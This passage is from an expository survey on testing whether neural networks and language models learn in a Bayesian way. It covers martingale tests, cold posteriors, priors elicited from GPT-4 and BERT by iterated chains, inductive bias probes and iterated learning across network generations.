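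The martingale test extends this idea to a series of predictions. If the data are interchangeable, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make later. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the learner with the Beta(5, 5) prior gives the next flip a 0.65 chance of heads. One more head would raise this to 0.667, and one more tail would lower it to 0.619. Weighted by their probabilities, these average

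0.65 × 0.667 + 0.35 × 0.619 = 0.65

Suppose another learner also starts at 0.65 but would move to 0.75 after a head and 0.62 after a tail. Its average prediction after the flip is 0.70. If this learner generates the next flip itself and then reads it, its probability of heads rises on average, even though its output contains no new information about the coin.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test six language models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the coin experiment, the models saw 50 flips and then generated 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the average result drifted along the generated sequence and whether successive results were related in the way the property requires. They compared both measures with the range a Bayesian model would produce by chance.

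Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common with 100 flips. In an experiment with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, and both failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

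Failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than those on short ones, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step will do so in 22% of sequences of 25 steps and 63% of sequences of 100. Falck and colleagues therefore based their main conclusions on short sequences. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3 on coins.

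The researchers also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt included more flips. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain more slowly than a Bayesian learner would, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. For comparison, they included Bayesian learners that count each flip as only a fraction of a flip, as the discounting coin learner does.

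Passing the martingale test wouldn't identify a learner's prior, or even show that the learner ignores the order of its data. The one-weight network with a constant step size passes because its upward and downward moves cancel on average, but it ends at 0.64 or 0.74 depending on the order. The full-count and discounting coin learners make the same predictions, so both pass, although their priors differ.

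The test also requires a model that can generate its own future data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) explains that the test can't be applied directly to DPT, a transformer that learns in context which actions to take. The paper therefore introduces two variants of DPT that can generate this data.

### How much the failures cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail the strict test, and measure how much accuracy the models lose as a result. Their measure is log loss, the number of bits a prediction assigns to what actually happens, which is higher for more surprising outcomes.

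Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.7, and a model predicts 0.6 when the examples come in one order and 0.8 when they come in another. The model loses an average of 0.036 bits per prediction compared with the Bayesian learner. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.7 and removes the loss, so all the loss in this example comes from order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the loss is always the sum of the loss that remains after averaging over orders and the extra loss from using a single order.

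Researchers tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on prompts containing 256 coin flips. They mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction to avoid extreme losses. With this adjustment, the models lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits more per prediction than a Bayesian learner. The researchers also trained models from scratch with different ways of encoding word position, and traced the order effects to the position encoding.

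This result concerns predictive accuracy, but studying a prior requires a stricter standard. In the example, a swing of 20 percentage points in the prediction worsened accuracy by only 0.036 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model's probability of heads was off by about 4 percentage points on average. A prior also has little effect after 256 flips, when even a Beta(5, 5) prior would have only 4% of the weight.

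Short prompts are more informative about the prior. On these prompts, the models' predictions, averaged over orders, stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian learner's. They were also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies, with the largest difference on the shortest prompts. But observed frequencies are a weak baseline because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The comparison therefore shows that the models give unseen symbols some probability, which many methods do without calculating a posterior.

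### Different seeds, different rules

In the question experiments by Qin and colleagues, networks trained on the same data sometimes learned different rules from different random seeds. A learner that sampled rules from the posterior would also produce a mixture like this, but the mixture alone doesn't show that the share of seeds learning each rule is that rule's posterior probability.

The single neuron from the section on untrained networks shows that a network doesn't always learn as Bayes' rule says. The rules "and" and "or" each had 14% of the posterior. The rule the neuron learned varied with the random seed, but after long training it was never either of these.

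A researcher can test whether the proportions follow Bayes' rule by adding evidence of known strength. Suppose 80 of 100 networks learn rule A from ambiguous data and 20 learn rule B, which gives odds of 4 to 1. The researcher then adds one example that is twice as probable under B. If the learner is a sampler, the odds should fall to 2 to 1, with about 67 of 100 networks learning A. Two such examples should make the odds even. Data that are equally probable under both rules shouldn't change the odds.

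The question experiments appear to fail the last part of this test. Qin and colleagues changed only the statements that the networks had to copy. These statements fit both rules for forming questions, yet changing them determined whether any networks learned the hierarchical rule. A Bayesian model that considers only the two question rules can't explain this effect. A model that considers grammars for whole sentences might, because the copied statements could be more probable under one grammar than another. The researcher would have to specify those grammars before looking at the results, because otherwise the model could fit almost anything.

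It also matters whether each network picks one hypothesis or blends them. A network that samples from its posterior follows a single rule in each run, and that rule can differ between runs, whereas one that averages over its posterior makes the same blended prediction every time. Wurgaft and colleagues model the learner as blending hypotheses, but the stable runs in the question experiments looked more like sampling.

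Seeds usually control several things, including the initial weights and the order of the data. If the initial weights cause the variation between seeds, it may reflect the network's prior over functions. If the order of the data causes it, the optimiser is at least partly responsible. The researcher can test which is the cause by fixing one and varying the other.

### Cold posteriors

A network's choices can also be more or less decisive than its posterior implies. Statisticians describe this with a temperature, T. For the learners in iterated learning that raise their posterior probabilities to a power r, T = 1/r. A learner that samples from its posterior has T = 1. At T = 1/2, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1.

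In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled network weights from an explicit posterior and averaged the networks' predictions. They varied a temperature T, where T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior and lower values concentrate it on the most probable weights. If the prior and likelihood had been right, T = 1 should have worked best, but predictions on images and film reviews improved when T was well below 1. This improvement became known as the cold-posterior effect. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way.

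Later work attributed much of the effect to how the researchers had specified the model. Aitchison (2021) argued that the labels in standard data sets are unusually reliable because their makers had discarded images that people disagreed about. A likelihood that ignores this selection gives each label too little weight, and lowering the temperature compensates. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used a sampling method that was more accurate but needed much more computation. They found little sign of the effect unless they trained on altered copies of the images, a standard technique called data augmentation. Altered copies aren't independent examples, so it's unclear how much each should count in the likelihood. The prior may also contribute, since independent bell curves for the weights are convenient but not necessarily realistic.

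The cold-posterior effect therefore doesn't show that networks can't be Bayesian. It does show that the usual training objective and a convenient distribution over weights may be the wrong likelihood and prior for a real network. A researcher who assumes T = 1 can also infer the wrong prior from the proportions of rules across seeds. If 94% of networks learn rule A from ambiguous data, a sampler with prior odds of 16 to 1 would explain it, but so would a learner at T = 1/2 with prior odds of 4 to 1. Adding examples that are twice as probable under B separates the two:

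| Examples favouring B | A's share at T = 1, prior odds 16 to 1 | A's share at T = 1/2, prior odds 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 89% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |

This works only if the researcher knows how strongly the learner counts each example. A learner at T = 1 that had a prior of 16 to 1 and counted every example twice would also produce the last column. This is the same ambiguity between prior and likelihood as before, and changing the data alone won't remove it.

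### Predicting the outcome and computing a posterior

A Bayesian description of a network can mean that a Bayesian model predicts what the network will do, or that the network computes a posterior internally. Good evidence that the model predicts the network's behavior can be almost no evidence that the network computes a posterior.

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) starts from a Bayesian model of a game in which people see a few numbers and guess which others follow the same rule. The model adds up the predictions of 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 50 to 60", weighting each by its posterior probability. The researchers generated 100,000 practice problems from this model and trained a transformer on them. On 51 new sets of numbers, the transformer's answers had a correlation of 0.997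 with the Bayesian model's, even though the transformer produces each answer in a single pass and never has to sum over hypotheses.

A transformer can come even closer to the exact answer on a narrower task. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer trained to track a hidden state that changes at random and is seen only through noisy symbols. The order of the symbols matters in this task, even for a Bayesian learner. On sequences of up to 20 symbols, the length used in training, the uncertainty in the transformer's predictions differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits at 50.

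The paper argues that the transformer has learned a general step-by-step procedure, because the error grows smoothly without jumping after the twentieth symbol. This is reasonable evidence against simple memorisation. But the error at 50 symbols is nearly 400 times the error within the training range, so even an extremely close match within that range may not hold under new conditions.

Language models can also apply Bayes' rule explicitly when a problem requires it. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, told several versions of ChatGPT how likely each of two cages was to be chosen, what balls each contained and which balls had been drawn, then asked which cage the balls came from. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, GPT-4 usually chose the right method but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. Because the prompt supplies the prior, the experiment tests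 whether a model can do the calculation but doesn't measure the prior that the model itself brings to an ambiguous problem.

Attributing behaviour to the learner or the data requires only the predictive claim, but that claim must meet a demanding standard. The model must still predict correctly when the researcher changes the data and leaves the prior alone. When the researcher changes the architecture or the initial weights, changing the prior should be enough to account for the new results. Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard, since they predicted conditions they hadn't fitted. Their model doesn't describe how a transformer trades off fit against complexity.

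The claim about mechanism matters if someone wants to find the prior inside the network and edit it. Testing the claim requires intervening on the network. For the coin task, a researcher could look for internal signals that encode the number of heads, change them, and check whether the prediction changes in line with Bayes' rule. Chlon and colleagues use tests of this kind to check whether such counts affect a model's predictions. Even a positive result would not locate the prior, because a network can use the right counts without storing a separate prior.

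### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest assumptions. If a network fails one of them, that doesn't invalidate the results of a crossed design, which can attribute a difference to the learner or the data without a Bayesian model.

| Test | What failure rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. If the network states probabilities, check that they are consistent with one another | Reading those outputs as posterior probabilities |
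| 2. Train many networks on the same examples in different imposed orders, or reorder the examples in a prompt | Bayesian models that treat the examples as interchangeable |
| 3. If the model can generate data, check whether its predictions drift as it reads its own output | The same models, even if the order of the original examples has no effect |
| 4. Compare the rules learned across seeds, then add evidence of known strength | A sampler at T = 1 that uses the assumed likelihood |
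| 5. Fit the prior on some data sets and predict the results on others | The chosen combination of hypotheses, prior, likelihood and way of answering |
| 6. Change the internal signals that seem to carry the evidence | The proposed mechanism, but not the predictive model |

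## Eliciting the priors of pretrained models

A pretrained language model has a fixed set of weights, so researchers have to infer its prior from its answers to prompts. If they treat the weights as the learner and the facts in the prompt as the data, the model's preferences before it reads those facts act as its prior. An elicited prior is the distribution that a chain of prompts settles into, interpreted as the model's prior.

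### A chain of prompts

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths ran such chains on GPT-4. One of them asks about men's lifespans:

1. The prompt gives a man's current age and asks how long he will live.
2. The model gives an answer, such as 82.
3. A computer draws a new age at random between 1 and 82.
4. The new age goes into the next prompt.

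The model's weights never change, so every learner in the chain has the same prior. If the model samples its answers from its posterior and interprets the data correctly, the convergence theorem implies that its later answers are draws from that prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. They set the temperature to 1, so the model sampled each token from its own probabilities.

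Six of the tasks were about everyday quantities, including lifespans, film takings and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier chains of people, though the researchers had to compare the distributions by eye. GPT-4's answers about pharaohs were more realistic than those of people, who overestimate the reigns because they assume modern lifespans.

The lifespan result depends on how the model interprets the question. The computer draws ages evenly across each man's life, so the age 40 is twice as probable for a man who dies at 45 as for one who dies at 90. If the model's answer is based only on how long 40-year-olds live, it ignores this difference. Suppose the model's prior is that half of men die at 45 and half at 90. An answer of 45 would then be followed by 90 about half the time, and an answer of 90 by 45 about a quarter of the time. The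 chain would settle with two thirds of its answers at 90, rather than the half in the model's prior.

The causal tasks allowed a numerical check. GPT-4 received the number of DNA fragments with an active gene in two groups of 16, one without a certain protein and one with it. It then estimated the strength of the background causes, w₀, and of the protein, w₁. When the protein promotes the gene, the chance of activity is w₀ without the protein and 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) with it. If GPT-4 estimated w₀ as 0.3 and w₁ as 0.7, the computer would generate the next results with a 30% chance of activity without the protein and a 79% chance with it.

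Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 for new judgements based on 8, 16 or 32 fragments. They tried to predict these judgements with the elicited prior, a flat prior, and a "sparse and strong" prior that psychologists had proposed for people, which favours a few strong causes.

| Prior | Error when the protein promotes the gene | Correlation | Error when it prevents activity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
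| Elicited | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Flat | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

The result only weakly supports the method, though the test was fair because the elicited prior had to predict answers from outside the chain. The elicited prior did slightly better than the flat one when the protein promoted the gene. When the protein prevented activity, the elicited prior had a higher correlation but a slightly larger error. All the errors are substantial on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the error may come from comparing GPT-4's answers with posterior means. If GPT-4 samples from the posterior, its answers would scatter around the mean even if the elicited prior were exactly right.

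The researchers also used chains to ask when three speculative events would happen. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. For superhuman AI, each prompt gave a year for human-level AI, which the computer had drawn uniformly at random between 2024 and the previous answer. The researchers assumed this uniform distribution for convenience, and there is no evidence that GPT-4 assumed it too. These medians are therefore harder to interpret as a prior than the answers about coins or genes.

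### False priors

In the coin task, GPT-4 read the results of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. Its answers gradually formed a U-shaped distribution, with most of the probability near "always heads" and "always tails". Zhu and Griffiths interpret this distribution as GPT-4's prior and note that chains of people behave similarly.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose the model has no view about coins and simply repeats the proportion it sees. After 7 heads in 10 it predicts 70 in 100, and the computer generates 10 new flips with a 70% chance of heads. The new flips average 7 heads, so the expected number of heads stays at 7 throughout the chain. But individual chains wander. A chain that reaches 10 heads stays there, because the model then predicts 100 in 100, and a chain that reaches 0 is stuck in the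 same way. Every chain eventually ends at 10 or 0. If q is the probability of ending at 10, then

10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 7, so q = 0.7

A chain that starts from 7 heads therefore ends at "always heads" 70% of the time and at "always tails" 30% of the time. It moves towards these extremes fairly quickly. The chance that two flips of the current coin differ is 0.42 at the start and falls by a tenth at each step, reaching about 0.12 after 12 steps.

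A maximiser with a flat prior would repeat the observed proportion. The chain would then make that flat prior look like a strong belief in biased coins, which Cui and Yu call a false prior.

The usual convergence checks may miss the problem. Zhu and Griffiths estimate that the coin chains converged after one step, even though the answers kept moving towards the extremes. They tested convergence in the causal tasks with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. If they also used it for the coins, it could have missed a distribution that was spreading equally in both directions.

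Cui and Yu propose changing the starting data and comparing the end points, which should differ if a model repeats proportions but not if it is a sampler. They tested six models at temperature 1:

| Model | Coins: same end point from different starts? | Coins: where the answers ended | Lifespans: same end point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | All heads or all tails, depending on the start | Yes |
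| GPT-4o | Yes | Almost always all heads | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | Similar to GPT-4o | The model tended to avoid all heads | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | A hump around one half | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | A hump around one half | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Mostly low shares of heads | Yes |

For GPT-4o mini, the share of chains that ended at "always heads" matched the prediction for a model that repeats proportions. GPT-4o gave the same result from every start, but Cui and Yu don't interpret it as a belief about coins. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave "always tails" but not "always heads". This small quirk was enough to push almost every chain to "always heads".

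All six models passed the lifespan test. None of them predicted that the men were about to die, as a model that only maximised the likelihood would have done, because the lifespan that makes a man's current age most probable is that age itself. The same model can therefore behave like a sampler on one question and not on another, so each task needs its own test.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model is a sampler. Suppose a model has a Beta(5, 5) prior and always reports its posterior mean. Its chain settles around one half wherever it starts, but with a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of the prior's 0.15. The humps from the two Claude models could be too narrow for the same reason.

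A model that fails to converge in a short chain could still be a sampler. A sampler with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, which favors heavily biased coins, would move between the extremes very slowly. After 12 steps, 79% of the initial difference between starting points would remain. Giving the model the same ten flips many times would distinguish a sampler like this from a model that repeats the proportion it is shown. After 7 heads in 10, the sampler's predictions for 100 flips would have a standard deviation of about 14 heads, while the other model would predict 70 every time.

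Cui and Yu tested only models from 2024, so their findings may not apply to later ones. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that the convergence theorem applies to language models if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. GPT-4o mini's coin chains and some language models' failures on the martingale test show that researchers can't assume this condition holds.

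### Chains of sentences in BERT

An earlier method used chains of word replacements to find out which sentences a model expects. BERT, a 2018 language model, learned to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly hid one word or word fragment in a sentence and drew a replacement from BERT's probabilities. Psychologists call this kind of chain serial reproduction. As in the game of telephone, the message changes a little at each step until it reflects what the participants expect to hear.

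However, BERT's probabilities for different positions may contradict one another. Suppose the only possible phrases are "hot soup" and "iced tea", which match, and "iced soup" and "hot tea", which don't. A model might produce a matching phrase 90% of the time when it fills in the first word, but only 60% of the time when it fills in the second. No single distribution over the phrases fits both figures, because the overall share of matching phrases can't be both 90% and 60%.

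After each full pass, 60% of the phrases match if the chain fills in the first word and then the second, and 90% match if it uses the reverse order. Yamakoshi and colleagues pick the position at random each time so that they don't have to choose an order, which gives 75% in this example. They rely on an earlier theorem showing that random choice leads to a single distribution. If the model learns the correct probabilities for each position, this distribution approaches the true distribution of the text with enough training data.

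Chains of sentences can also get stuck. Once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", any one of the three words is very unlikely to change on its own. Some chains produced the same sentence for 5,000 passes. The researchers fixed this by occasionally hiding the whole sentence and starting again. They discarded the first 1,000 passes and then kept one sentence every 500 passes so that the samples would be nearly independent.

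They compared 5,000 of these sentences with BERT's training text and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two rankings of words by frequency. The chains produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions, and some sentences were odd, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

The training text was available here, so the researchers could compare the elicited prior with it. Any differences may come from the learner, but the sampling method can also cause them. Another method of sampling from the same BERT model gave a correlation of only 0.48.

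### Fine-tuning on small data sets

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies a pretrained model's bias without a chain. Its inductive bias probe fine-tunes copies of the model on many small data sets and examines how each copy extrapolates. The researcher first proposes a world model, which specifies the hidden state behind each input. In one task, a walker moves along a line of five positions. The input is a list of moves, and the hidden state is the walker's position. If the walker starts at the left end, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second position.

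For each small data set, the researchers gave every position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs, and then had it label new inputs. Positions that the examples didn't cover had no single correct label. But a model that generalizes by position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that end in the same position, and should be able to give different labels to lists that end in different positions. The researchers scored both properties, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model.

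The test was repeated on networks with the same architecture but random initial weights, which separates the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. The other task in the table uses the board game Othello, where the hidden state is the position of the pieces.

| Task and network | Same state, same label: random weights | Same state, same label: pretrained | Different states, different labels: random weights | Different states, different labels: pretrained |
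|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Line, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

On the line task, pretraining made both networks much more likely to treat equivalent inputs alike. Pretraining didn't have this effect on the Othello transformer, and it made that network worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to group boards by their legal next moves because they were pretrained to predict those moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for boards with different ones.

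Despite these low scores, pretraining appears to have taught the transformer something useful about the board. When trained to predict which colour had more pieces, the pretrained version reached 95.6% accuracy and the version with random initial weights reached 75.4%. The scores depend on how much data the probe uses. Increasing the number of Othello examples from 10 to 500 lowered the pretrained transformer's score for treating equivalent boards alike from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing boards from 0.36 to 0.85. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if the fine-tuning sets are the same size.

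The best-known experiment with the probe used a transformer that was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted orbits almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that described its answers. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law from a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

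They also ran a smaller test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the force at ten of them, without labeling those values as forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. The test used few solar systems and no fine-tuning, so it is much weaker evidence about the models' biases than the full probe would provide.

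The failure on planets might come from the data or from the learner. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show in *From Kepler to Newton* that the learner matters a great deal. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 chunks, so it had to learn from the data which chunks were close together in space. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training to make long predictions stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

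When given 100 past positions, the network's internal signals encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When given only two, they encoded the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Changing the learner changed what the network represented about the orbits. But this doesn't show that the two-position network would pass the inductive bias probe, because a network can encode a quantity without using it in a new task. The 100-position network predicted orbits more accurately, so better prediction didn't bring it closer to Newton's account.

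### Errors that favour probable text

A model's mistakes can also provide evidence about its prior. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text. They describe the choice of an answer with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The prior, P(output), is the probability of the answer as a piece of text. The prior shouldn't matter when a task has only one correct answer, because the likelihood of every other answer is zero. But a network doesn't learn the likelihood perfectly, so wrong answers still get some probability.

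A model decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet might treat the coded message as 90 times as probable under the correct sentence as under a similar wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the correct one in ordinary text, the model will favour the wrong sentence by about 11 to 1. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, in one case changing the unusual name "Annathon" to "Annabeth" in the decoded sentence.

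The researchers tested this account with ordinary news sentences and with improbable ones, which they made by replacing some words and shuffling the order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly and 13% of the improbable ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

This comparison changes the prior while the rule of the task stays the same, but it may not keep the model's likelihood fixed. The coded forms of common words probably appeared more often in the training data, so the model may also have learned the cipher better for those words. Testing GPT-4 on encoding gives some idea of the size of this effect, because the probable sentence is then the input. Its accuracy was 21% for probable inputs and 11% for improbable ones. The odds of a correct answer therefore differed by a factor of about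 2, compared with about 7 for decoding. This effect may explain part of the decoding result, but probably not all of it.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to predict which problems will be hard for language models, without claiming that the models calculate a prior and a likelihood. They also predict that models will do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. As predicted, GPT-4 was much better at the 13-place cipher than at a two-place cipher, which is about 60 times less common in internet text.

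Further training to reason step by step reduces these errors without removing the pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It had less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models did, but some differences between rare and common tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder.

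o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it generated far more text while reasoning about the rarer second-letter task. A newer model that gets every answer right could therefore still have the same preference for probable text. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much text it generates while reasoning or test it on harder problems.

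### What an elicited prior contains

All these methods separate what the model already had in its weights from the new data in a prompt or a small fine-tuning set. They don't separate the causes of what is in the weights. If pretraining itself followed Bayes' rule, the elicited prior would be the posterior from pretraining:

elicited prior of h ∝ P(pretraining text | h) × original prior of h

Suppose a chain shows that a model favours rule A over rule B by 4 to 1. The original learner may have had no preference, with the pretraining text favouring A by 4 to 1. Or the learner may have favoured B by 4 to 1, with the text favouring A by 16 to 1. Both histories give the same elicited prior, so running more chains on the finished model can't distinguish them. If pretraining didn't follow Bayes' rule, the learner's odds and the text's odds may not multiply to give the model's odds.

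An elicited prior also reflects any training done after pretraining. Developers usually train chat models to follow requests and avoid certain topics. Zhu and Griffiths note that language models often decline to speculate about elections, markets or disasters.

The fixed wording of the prompt can also affect the result. A chain gradually removes the influence of the starting numbers, but the instructions appear at every step. Cui and Yu's coin prompt describes the task as evaluating "the bias in a coin", which may itself suggest that the coin is unfair. Rerunning the chain with different wording would test this. Zhu and Griffiths did so for causes that promote an effect, using four other stories besides the one about genes. In each case, GPT-4's elicited prior resembled the human one.

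Separating the pretraining text's contribution to an elicited prior from the original learner's requires at least one more model, pretrained with either the text or the learner changed. For a large language model, that means repeating the pretraining with this change and then running the same chain of prompts on both models.

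## Running iterated learning on network weights

A chain of prompts leaves a model's weights unchanged, but researchers can also run iterated learning by training each network on data produced by the one before it. What researchers can learn from such a chain depends on each new network's initial weights.

### Restarting or continuing

Each generation can start from the same initial weights or from a fresh draw from the same distribution. Then only data pass from one network to the next, as the convergence theorem assumes. Alternatively, the same network can keep training, so that each generation also inherits the previous generation's weights.

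The one-weight coin network from earlier, whose estimate of the chance of heads moves a tenth of the way towards each result, shows how much this matters. Suppose the first network's weight is 0.8 and each network produces ten flips for the next. After ten flips, a network's weight is 35% its starting value (0.9¹⁰) and 65% the flips. The second network's average weight is therefore

restarted from 0.5: 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.695

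continued from 0.8: 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.8

In the restarted chain, the average keeps moving towards 0.5 and reaches 0.504 after ten generations. In the continued chain, the average stays at 0.8, while individual networks drift towards "always heads" or "always tails", like the chains of prompts that repeat proportions. The original starting weight affects a continued chain only once, so its influence can't build up.

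Simulations of language evolution usually start each generation with a new, untrained learner. In *An iterated learning model of language change*, Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024) have each new pupil learn from a limited set of meanings paired with signals. The pupil trains one network to turn meanings into signals and another to turn signals into meanings. It also trains the two together, so that a meaning can be recovered from the signal it produces. Bunyan and colleagues conclude that this joint training is important for the language that evolves, so the result of a chain of new pupils reflects their training objective as well as their initial weights.

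### Small networks and the meaning of "most"

Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, used restarted chains to study quantifiers, which are words such as "some", "most" and "few". If most cats sleep, and everything that sleeps is alive, then most cats are alive. "Most" is upward monotone, meaning that a true sentence stays true when the second group (here, things that sleep) is enlarged. "Few" is downward monotone, meaning that a true sentence stays true when that group shrinks. "An even number of" has neither property. Linguists have proposed that the simple quantifiers of every language are monotone or combinations of monotone ones.

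In the simulation, each of ten objects was either inside or outside a group, which gives 1,024 possible situations. A network's quantifier was its set of true-or-false answers to these situations. Every generation had ten new networks with random weights, and each learned from the answers of a randomly chosen network in the previous generation. The chains ran for 300 generations.

The researchers scored each quantifier from 0 to 1 by how close it was to monotone. "Some" scores 1, "between 3 and 5" scores 0.75 and "an even number of" scores 0.001. (A later book by two of the same researchers mistakenly lists 0.75 as the score for "some".) Networks with random weights mostly had low scores. In chains with a moderate amount of training, the average score rose close to 1. With too little training, the networks mostly kept their random starting behaviour, so the score stayed low. With too much,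 they copied their predecessors so accurately that the chain hardly changed.

These chains did not recover the networks' prior over functions. Untrained networks are direct draws from that prior, and they are rarely monotone. A chain of samplers with that prior would have returned to low scores, and sooner with less data. The high scores must therefore come from how the networks train on their predecessors' answers, and such scores appear only with certain amounts of training.

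About 79% of the perfectly monotone quantifiers copied or reversed a single input, a narrower preference that the score did not capture. A quantifier that copies the third input, for example, is true exactly when the third object is in the group. It works like a name, whereas no ordinary quantifier depends on one particular object. Rules of this kind were also among the most probable for the single neuron in the section on untrained networks.

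Carcassi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they shuffled the objects after the older network had answered and before the younger one trained. The chains now settled on quantifiers that either gave nearly the same answer in every situation or switched from false to true (or the reverse) at roughly a certain number of objects. The shuffling explains why the quantifiers came to depend on number, because a rule about particular objects couldn't be passed on once the objects were shuffled. But it can't explain the thresholds by itself, because only 22 of the 2,048 quantifiers that depend purely on number are monotone, so the preference for thresholds came from the networks.

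Separate experiments on learning speed support the direction of this preference. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". Across a much wider range of quantifiers, the less monotone ones were harder to learn.

### The argument for bias amplification

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models trained on the output of language models will exaggerate whatever biases they start with. The paper models this process as a chain of Bayesian agents that share a prior. Each agent updates on its predecessor's data, then does a task that rules out unsuitable hypotheses. It picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and generates data from it. The paper argues that after enough generations, every agent will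 be certain of a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior.

This result differs from the convergence theorem, although *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* presents it as an application of that theorem. Suppose three hypotheses have priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A chain of samplers would keep those proportions. According to Ren and colleagues' argument, the chain would end with only the first hypothesis, if that is the peak it reaches. They point out that this could be useful if the favoured hypothesis is good, but it would also discard another good hypothesis that was only slightly less probable.

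The conclusion depends on conditions that its statement omits. For example, the earlier maximisers that received one data point never settled on a single hypothesis. Ren and colleagues base their proof on a comparison with expectation-maximisation, which improves an estimate step by step until it reaches a peak. A real chain passes on a finite, random sample, which can push it off the peak again. The peak may also be only local, so chains with different starts could end in different places.

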